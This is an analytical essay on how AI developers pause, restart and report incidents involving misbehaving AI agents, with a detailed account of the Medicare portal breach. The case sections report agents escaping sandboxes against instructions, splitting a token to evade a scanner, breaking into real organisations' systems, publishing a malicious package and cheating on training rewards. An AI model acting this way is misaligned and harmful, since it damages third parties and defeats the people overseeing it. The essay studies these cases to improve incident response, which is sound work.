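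After Control Room silences a model, the research process using it may keep running, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A program that an agent has already started could presumably keep running too, so responders to a break-in still need the power to isolate the machine. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has given no figures on how often it has used the switch or how many false alerts led to a stop.

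OpenAI relies on separate systems for its public products, and says these can already take a model down. It needed a new switch for research because research jobs are spread across the company.

### When does a pause pay?

Suppose a needless pause costs C, and failing to stop a real incident costs H. If p is the chance that an alert is real, then pausing wastes C with probability 1 − p, and carrying on loses H with probability p. Pausing is the cheaper choice when

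pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + H).

With C at $100,000 and H at $10 million, the threshold is 100,000/10,100,000, or about 1%. A responder who is 95% sure that an alert is false should therefore still pause. OpenAI's word "conclusively" implies roughly this standard.

The threshold depends heavily on how much harm the pause would prevent and how much it would cost. If the pause would come so late that it prevented only a tenth of the harm, the amount at stake would fall to $1 million and the threshold would rise to about 9%. If the pause would cut off a public service and cost customers $2 million, the threshold would be about 17% (2/12). The person on call for a public model therefore needs more evidence for a full shutdown than a researcher needs to stop a test, and should look for a narrower measure first.

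The formula treats each alert separately, but someone has to answer all of them. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 jobs a day and its monitors wrongly flag 0.1% of them. That gives 50 false pages a day. At 30 minutes each, they take 25 responder-hours, more than one person could cover even working around the clock. If someone from each of three teams spends half an hour on every page, the total is 75 hours.

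Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026 with its reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks a model trains on. A person had to judge each environment that the monitors flagged. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that faults began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them.

The number of false alarms also affects whether pausing makes sense. Suppose that every ten days there is one real incident, which the monitors always catch, and 500 false alarms. Any given alarm then has about a 0.2% chance of being real, which is below the 1% threshold. Pausing every time would cost $50 million to prevent $10 million of harm.

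The first of two solutions is to check alarms before pausing the system. If responders can clear 90% of the false alarms within half an hour, 50 remain alongside the real one, and the chance that a remaining alarm is real rises to about 2%. Pausing is worthwhile once responders can clear more than 80%. This is a decent argument for a rule like OpenAI's, provided most of the harm doesn't happen during that half hour.

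The other way is to make the pause cheaper. If software stops only the flagged job, at a cost of $1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.01%. Stopping all 500 harmless jobs would cost $500,000, well below the $10 million saved, and the software wouldn't have to wait for someone to wake up. These numbers are invented, and some harms can't sensibly be priced, but the result holds over a wide range of values. Software can safely make small stops on weak evidence, but a person needs to review the evidence before a large one.

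### Automatic stops and human judgement

An automatic stop has the advantage of speed. Anthropic's new classifier for cyber evaluations blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. With a switch that takes 35 seconds, an agent can keep acting until the switch takes effect. A person who has to wake up and read a transcript is much slower still.

Automatic stops also don't depend on anyone's willingness to spoil a colleague's experiment. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI's responders could make the same mistake, especially with 30 minutes to decide and after dozens of false alarms. A second person should therefore review any decision to dismiss a severe alert, even if the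 review happens after the 30 minutes are up.

The case for human judgement is strongest where people depend on the service. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that the model's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks unrelated to security. When the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue, but the task ends for customers who reach the model through their own software.

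Suppose an agent is moving a clinic's appointments to a new booking system when an automated monitor stops it halfway. The appointments are now split between the two systems, and the clinic's staff may not know. A person might have seen that the flagged action was harmless, or let the agent finish the transfer before investigating. Developers can reduce such damage by giving the customer a list of what the agent completed and by having agents work in steps that are safe to interrupt.

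Letting the user decide also has a weakness, because the user wants the task finished. This is tolerable when the monitor has flagged a clumsy command on the user's own files. If the agent seems to be breaking into somebody else's system, the developer's staff should decide, since the user may be careless or the attacker.

Monitors also miss things. In a pilot review in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Research from Anthropic and others has also found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its goals (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). So staff need the right to stop a system on their own suspicion, even without an alert.

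A switch that stops everything when it fails suits research, where stopping mainly causes delay. On a public service, a fault in the same switch would cause an outage for every customer, much like the outage caused by a failed control plane at OpenAI in December 2024. A developer could compromise by having a failed switch cut off only the riskier functions, such as running code and browsing the web, and leave ordinary conversation available.

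### How OpenAI and Anthropic restarted

Both companies stopped and restarted several kinds of work in 2026, mostly training and evaluation. The long-horizon model was the only deployed system involved, and only OpenAI's staff used it.

| What stopped | For how long | Published condition for the restart |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Not given | New tests based on its failures, a monitor that follows whole sessions and a replay of past misbehaviour |
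| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Internet access blocked and newly found flaws fixed |
| Anthropic's internal cyber evaluations | "Briefly" | A real-time classifier, a check of recent transcripts and stronger isolation |
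| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations | Not given, but over by 31 August | Outside testers' commitment to a set of safety practices |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, and longer for some | A real-time classifier, plus manual review or an updated classifier for the rest |
| Changes to Anthropic's training environments | About a month from April | Fresh certification of each repaired environment |

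None of the accounts behind this table names the person or committee that approved the restart. Several also gave the conditions for restarting only after work had resumed, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company set those conditions in advance or afterwards described what it had managed to do.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted the results publicly on GitHub because the benchmark's instructions said to. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it. In another case, the model split a login token into two pieces so that a security scanner would not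 recognise it.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model, wrote new tests based on these failures and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session, since each step could look acceptable on its own. To test the monitor, staff replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity and then restored limited access.

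That last judgement looks generous in one case. The model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI acknowledges that the replays were an imperfect test, because the model might not try the same thing twice.

Still, this is the best published example of a restart for a deployed system. OpenAI used real failures as the test, brought the model back to a limited group and kept monitoring it. It reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks. That claim covers only this deployment; OpenAI published it a week after the Hugging Face attack.

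### OpenAI's training pauses

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided job by job what else could resume. Safety and alignment work moved to the new, more secure environments first. This order was sensible because the company needed the results of that work to judge the other restarts.

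OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. On 18 August it intended to gather more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before going ahead with the large one. It restarted the large run ten days later. In its announcement, OpenAI credited the new safety and security requirements for the restart but did not mention what the smaller runs had found. It did report good test results for Astra itself. In a simulated cyber test with tempting shortcuts, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take them in 56% of cases and Astra never did.

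In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The suspension lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the repaired environments. The agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

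OpenAI fixed those flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. Searching for unknown routes is a much better condition for a restart than closing the known ones, which is what OpenAI did in July. However, no search can show that none are left.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood described their own set of vulnerabilities on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

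### Anthropic's halted evaluations and frozen environments

Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations after finding that Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests. An outside tester's environment had been open to the internet by mistake. Anthropic let outside testers resume once they agreed to practices such as verifying the sandbox before each evaluation and checking that every task has a solution, since agents often look for forbidden methods when a task is impossible.

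Anthropic restarted its higher-risk training environments in groups. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, while some environments were still waiting for human review and others for a better classifier. Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*) that it had paused the environments to gain time for real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes. Restarting in parts is less disruptive than an all-or-nothing decision and reduces the pressure to approve the doubtful parts along with the safe ones.

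Anthropic had also frozen all changes to its training environments in April, before any of these incidents. It was producing environments faster than it could check them, and had discovered that some runs were accidentally training on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze, staff rebuilt the system and tested the existing environments. They flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

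So routine checks had missed flaws in at least one environment in ten, and people found this out only when they stopped adding new ones. A developer that releases often could learn something similar from an occasional planned freeze, without waiting for an incident. Anthropic concedes that some flawed environments still get through, even after its own freeze.

Anthropic also rolled back a training run in February, after signs of cheating appeared during the training of a model called Mythos Preview. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned to cheat.

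### Commercial pressure to resume

Every day of a pause costs money, and that cost is easier to see than the harm the pause prevents. OpenAI said its new security work had been very costly and had delayed research. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were also both preparing to sell shares to the public, and their different approaches to pausing could put their releases on different schedules.

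In mid-August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training environments for several weeks, and the pauses were probably under way when it made those statements. They were narrower than OpenAI's, so they may be consistent with what Anthropic said, but nobody outside the company could have judged that at the time.

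In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on the allegation. The September pause is some evidence against it, because OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and says it lost ground to competitors by doing so.

On 30 November, OpenAI called for developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability, so that cautious companies would not suffer commercially. This would help with pauses that last for months but do little for an urgent decision in the middle of the night. The best protection for that decision is a rule the company adopted before it had anything to lose. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already committed the company to pausing development if a model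 reached the Critical level of cyber capability.

In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job. Most had met them by early summer. A developer can likewise write restart conditions on the day it pauses a system, before anyone knows how hard they will be to meet. If the conditions later prove unreasonable, the approver can change them, but should have to record the change and the reason.

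### Safety committees and boards

OpenAI has two bodies that could review a restart. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees the company's safety practices independently of management. OpenAI says its investigation and repairs went through its established review processes, but does not say whether either body approved a restart or could have refused one.

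Neither kind of committee can help much with stopping a system, because its members may take a day to assemble and would know less than the people reading the logs. They are better placed to decide on restarts after a serious incident, when there is time to read the evidence and the person asking for approval usually has a deadline.

An advisory group is weak here because management, which feels the commercial pressure most, can overrule it. A developer could require the group's agreement before restoring any system that has caused serious harm, and send disagreements to the board committee. This would delay some safe restarts. To limit the delay, the committee should review only the largest cases and leave paused jobs and tightened filters to the staff who handle them every day.

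Boards also need to see decisions that never reached them. A quarterly record could list each severe alert, how long staff took to decide, who dismissed it and whether the same problem came back. If staff dismissed nearly every alert, the monitors might be poor or staff might be under pressure, and the board should find out which. OpenAI has agreed to give one outside assessor, Apollo Research, access to flagged behaviour and records of interventions. Apollo will use them to judge whether the safeguards would detect a model covertly working against its developers, but the same records could also show how often people decided to let a flagged model continue.

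## How should the developer coordinate with customers, affected organisations and regulators?

A developer can stop its own model, but only the affected organisation can change its passwords or repair its server, and it can't start until it knows there is a problem. In 2026 Anthropic identified incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations, and it notified affected organisations three days later. OpenAI took about four weeks to tell an Australian government agency.

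### One owner for outside contact

In the Incident Command System, a liaison officer deals with other organisations. An AI developer's liaison should report directly to the incident commander and be responsible for all contact with customers, cloud partners, affected organisations and regulators. Other people can still do much of the talking, such as an engineer who explains a log file to an affected organisation's engineer. The liaison should know what each person has said, so that recipients don't get conflicting accounts.

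The developer also has to receive information from others. A partner may hold the missing evidence, as Hugging Face did when it found the address of an OpenAI service during its own investigation. If the partner reports it to a sales manager or a support queue, the incident commander may not hear of it for days.

Before any incident, the liaison should keep a list that gives a named contact and a deputy at each partner, with a phone number that works at night and the actions each person may take. The Frontier Model Forum thinks companies respond better if they already know the outside parties they will need.

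Organisations that an agent breaks into will usually not be on the list, so the liaison should telephone the victim's head of security and, if that fails, ask the national cyber agency for help. The liaison should keep trying until a person confirms that they have understood, because an unacknowledged email shouldn't count as notice.

### What outsiders can stop themselves

The exact powers depend on contracts and on how each product works, but they usually divide like this:

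| Who | What they can stop | What they need the developer for |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud platform that sells the model | Access through its own platform | Access elsewhere, and any repair to the model |
| A business customer | The model in its own product, and the tools and passwords it gave an agent | Other customers' use, and changes to the model's weights |
| An outside evaluator | Its own tests, and the network connections of its test environment | Tests on the developer's machines or with other evaluators |
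| An organisation that an agent has entered | The agent's way in, by changing passwords, blocking addresses or taking a site offline | The agent itself, and a record of what it did |

Only the developer can withdraw a model everywhere and search for the same behaviour among all its users. It may still need help from its cloud partners, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and if a platform doesn't share customers' data, the developer may also have to ask it for the logs.

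Contracts should let each party stop the system before explaining why. For instance, an evaluator who sees an agent on the open internet should cut the connection and then call the developer. The call matters because if a customer switches off a misbehaving agent without telling the developer, the problem remains for everyone else.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, during training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an internal model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model had trouble finding the figure and then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance.

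The model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read internal files and source code and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen anyone's medical records. The model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and no customer was using it. But if a public agent broke into a server, its developer would have to notify the victim in much the same way.

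On 23 November the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case in parliament. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, used them to build a timeline in Australian Eastern time:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 am |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
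| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check and begin triage |
| 14 September | Staff begin to check whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | Testers confirm the flaw, and the agency takes the portal offline at 6 pm |
| 17 September | The agency's security chief briefs advisers to its minister, Katy Gallagher |
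| 19 September | Gallagher's staff tell the Prime Minister's office |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach to reporters in New York on 23 September, local time.

### OpenAI's delay and the government's

Nobody is known to have noticed the breach for the first 54 days. Neither OpenAI's monitoring nor Services Australia's had detected it. Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the agency might never have found out without the email.

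OpenAI alone was responsible for the next 29 days of delay. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, but they did not discuss the breach, according to Guardian Australia, as cited in a Romanian report, Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

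After the email arrived, the agency needed another five and a half days to take the portal offline, and the Prime Minister's office did not hear for nine days. OpenAI shares the blame for the first day and a half because it chose a mailbox that staff checked once a day. The government was mostly responsible for the later delay, because although Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, its staff read the email on a Friday and did not begin checking the flaw until Monday.

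OpenAI's email described the matter as a "security vulnerability", which probably contributed to the agency handling it as one. Staff first confirmed that the flaw existed, then rated the incident as low impact. The email also said that a model had read files and created one, so a careful reader could have seen that an intrusion had already happened. A plainer first sentence would have made this harder to miss.

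The government also had no one in charge of telling its own specialists. On 19 September a member of Gallagher's staff texted the agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, to ask whether he had involved the national AI Safety Institute. He had not, because his team had focused on verifying the breach, limiting it and searching for others. Those were sensible priorities for a technical team, but someone else should have been notifying the specialists.

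The delay mattered because the flaw was still there on 15 September, 88 days after OpenAI's model had used it, and anyone else who found it could have used it too. An email in mid-August would have let the agency fix the flaw about a month earlier.

### What OpenAI admitted and promised

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. On 6 October, Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he concluded that a company should tell affected parties even when it has only partial information, and should use the right channels to reach all the relevant parts of government.

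In its apology to Australia, OpenAI promised to notify any other affected agency promptly and directly, then send updates as it learned more. It also offered the agencies dedicated support and planned a taskforce of independent Australian experts (Tilo, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches*). A limit in hours or days would have been a stronger promise, because it is hard to hold a company to "promptly".

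Three other Australian bodies were affected. OpenAI told the Victorian Department of Health on 10 September and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September. It did not contact the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare until 24 September because that case fell below its threshold for disclosure. The reason, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026), was that the activity "seemed consistent with public access".

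That threshold looks too high. OpenAI said its agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls. A failed attempt is worth reporting because the target can then check whether anyone else has succeeded.

At the hearing, an opposition politician asked whether OpenAI's staff had used AI to write the email to Services Australia. Kwon didn't think so but offered to check. Guardian Australia then reported, according to Antena 3, that the legal and security teams had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, and that people had checked the final text. Using AI probably didn't affect the delay, but a liaison who kept a record of each message could have given Kwon the right answer before he testified.

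### Anthropic's review of July 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

Suspicious transcripts turned up on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs. On Monday 27 July it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment was involved. It published its account on 30 July.

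The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against misuse.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
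- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. It was available for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to go further.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third when it published. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic also told PyPI's staff about the package, but it didn't report contacting the owners of the other 14 systems that ran it. A liaison needs to ask who else might have been affected, besides the organisations that an agent clearly broke into.

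Anthropic notified people three days after identifying its incidents, including a weekend, while OpenAI took 29 days or more. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, whose review covered billions of evaluation and training runs. But the size of that review better explains why OpenAI was slow to find the Medicare breach than why it waited to notify people after recording it. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that his company would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner", which fits what it did in July.

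### Legal deadlines

The main AI laws for developers of the most capable models deal with reports to governments, so a developer can meet every deadline below without telling an affected organisation that the developer's model broke into its systems. Privacy laws and contracts may require the developer to tell the organisation. Where they don't, the developer decides whether to do so.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | In force |
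|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since August 2025 |
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | The same, graded by harm | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Voluntary, for companies that have signed |
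| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour notice | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |

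New York amended its law before it took effect, and other governments may change theirs, so a developer's lawyers should check the current wording before relying on any summary.

California's definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, if someone is hurt or killed. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach probably would not have counted, because it hurt nobody and nothing published about it suggests that kind of deception.

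Australia has no mandatory reporting law for AI companies yet. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", and intends to introduce legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told an inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

### When the clock starts

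A reporting deadline can start well before anyone understands the incident. Under the EU code, the deadline starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. In the version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025, the 72-hour deadline could start as soon as the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

Suppose an engineer sees strong evidence of a reportable incident at 10 am on Monday. Investigators confirm it on Wednesday, and the lawyers decide on Friday that the law applies. If the reporting period began when the engineer saw the evidence, the report was due at 10 am on Thursday. The incident record should therefore show when each person first saw important evidence, and the liaison should calculate every deadline from the earliest plausible start time. If the incident turns out not to be reportable, the developer can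 correct the report.

OpenAI says in its governance framework that it gathers information about a reportable incident from the investigation and repair work. This suits a 15-day reporting deadline, but a two-day deadline may pass before the investigation has produced much. Somebody should therefore consider on the first day whether the law requires a report.

### Lawyers and evidence

Lawyers have good reasons to check what a developer tells outsiders. A victim may quote an early admission in court, and a mistaken statement can mislead people who rely on it. But containment shouldn't wait for these checks. The developer could give lawyers perhaps two hours to check a short factual notice based on an approved template, while the full report goes through normal review.

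OpenAI's lawyers helped to draft the Medicare email, but the company hasn't published how many of the 29 days legal review took. That figure would be useful because a faster investigation wouldn't have helped much if the draft was waiting for approval.

Late notice can also leave the victim without evidence. Services Australia's staff checked their logs to see whether the model had done more than OpenAI described. Many organisations delete logs after a few weeks or months, and then have to rely on the developer's account. The developer should save the agent's full transcript, its commands, the network addresses it used, and the times with their time zone, and give the victim the relevant part.

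If the agent left files on the victim's server, the developer should tell the victim where the files are and leave them in place. Deleting them through the same unauthorised access would be another intrusion and could destroy evidence the victim needs.

The developer and the affected organisation also have to agree on when to disclose an incident. Gallagher's staff had read that OpenAI would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and worried that it would announce the breach before the government was ready. McDonald planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A short delay is reasonable while the affected organisation fixes the flaw, but it shouldn't be able to block publication indefinitely, because other organisations may have the same flaw. A fixed publication date, with a few days' extension if repairs are late, would be fairer to those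 organisations.

### Early notice or accurate notice

The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can produce premature and unreliable reports if they are set as though the developer already knew the root cause. It also worries that broad definitions will make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in lenient rules, but these concerns have some merit. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. If many such notices turned out to be mistaken, recipients would start to ignore them.

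The Medicare case suggests that delaying a notice is a poor way to make it accurate. After at least four weeks of checking, OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials. Agency staff repeated this assurance in a briefing for their minister on 18 September. Ten days later, IT-Online reports, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A notice in August might have contained the same mistake, but the agency would have had an extra month to find it.

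Early notice and accuracy conflict mainly when the first message has to explain everything. The EU code avoids this with a brief initial report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it ends. The same approach works for victims, but they need updates much more often.

Assuming that OpenAI's security team already had the basic facts on 12 August, it could have told Services Australia by telephone that:

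- A model had broken into the Medicare statistics portal on 19 June, through a flaw that might still be open.
- It had read internal files and written one.
- OpenAI did not yet know whether it had taken credentials, so the agency should replace any stored there.
- A named person at OpenAI would answer questions at any hour and call again the next day.

The developer should send the same message in writing, so that the people who have to act on it don't rely on someone's memory of a call. If it reports "no evidence", it should say which records staff have checked, because the phrase alone can mean that they searched thoroughly or that they have hardly looked.

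It would be reasonable for the developer to notify an organisation when it has good reason to believe that a model got past one of the organisation's access controls or tried to. Visits to public pages would not trigger a notice. If the developer is wrong, the recipient loses some hours of work, which is usually much less harmful than leaving a real security hole open for a month.

### Sharing warnings between developers

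Other developers may have the same problem without knowing it. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's public disclosure. If OpenAI had warned other developers in late May, when some of its staff first saw agents reach the internet, Anthropic might have started sooner, though its earliest incidents had already happened by then.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had a channel for such warnings since March 2025, when they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities, including autonomy. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve their incident plans. An agent's escape from a test might qualify under autonomy, but the agreement's examples mostly concern attackers and what a model can do. Adding a separate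 category for unauthorised actions by agents would make it clear that the agreement covers such an escape.

The Forum points out that companies will share less if every private warning creates a legal duty to report. An Australian government review of the Medicare breach tried to address a similar fear. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists several of the review's 18 recommendations. One is that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits, and another is legal protection for developers and others who report incidents and near misses.

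The review also suggested considering a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The threat of prosecution may make developers more careful, but it also gives them a reason not to report near misses. To encourage reporting, the government could limit how prosecutors may use honest reports made promptly, while still letting them prove the underlying conduct from other evidence.

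### Who should investigate?

The developer has to run the first investigation because it holds the logs, knows its own systems and needs the answers to contain the harm. But it then decides which questions to ask and what to publish while its reputation, and perhaps a court case, is at stake.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, which helped to examine the attack, wants outside researchers to lead investigations into the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. Investigators would first establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it deceived people or worked with other copies of itself. They would then look for the cause in training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it.

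METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough investigation would include retraining a model without parts of its data to see what changed. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish basic facts. In July, Anthropic was discussing a review of this general kind with METR, which would include access to all the transcripts and some access to the models.

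METR would be an obvious candidate to carry out these investigations, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether they're needed. Giving investigators access to unreleased models also creates security risks, and few people have the skills to do the work. The Australian Computer Society has asked where the government will find them. These practical objections are reasons to reserve independent investigations for serious cases, as METR proposes, but not to leave those cases to the developer alone, because outsiders currently can't check its account of its own decisions.

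The proposal concentrates on why a model misbehaved, but an investigation should also cover the people who responded. For the Medicare breach, that means finding out who at OpenAI knew about it on 12 August, who decided to wait, and who chose the mailbox. Staff interviews and internal messages would answer these questions much faster than experiments on the model.

Government reviews have their own conflicts of interest. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran Australia's rapid review with several other agencies, including Services Australia, which had taken a day and a half to notice OpenAI's email. The government published the recommendations in November but withheld the findings, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason. A better arrangement would put someone from outside both the company and the affected agencies in charge, and require them to publish a version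 of the findings with a list of what they left out and why.
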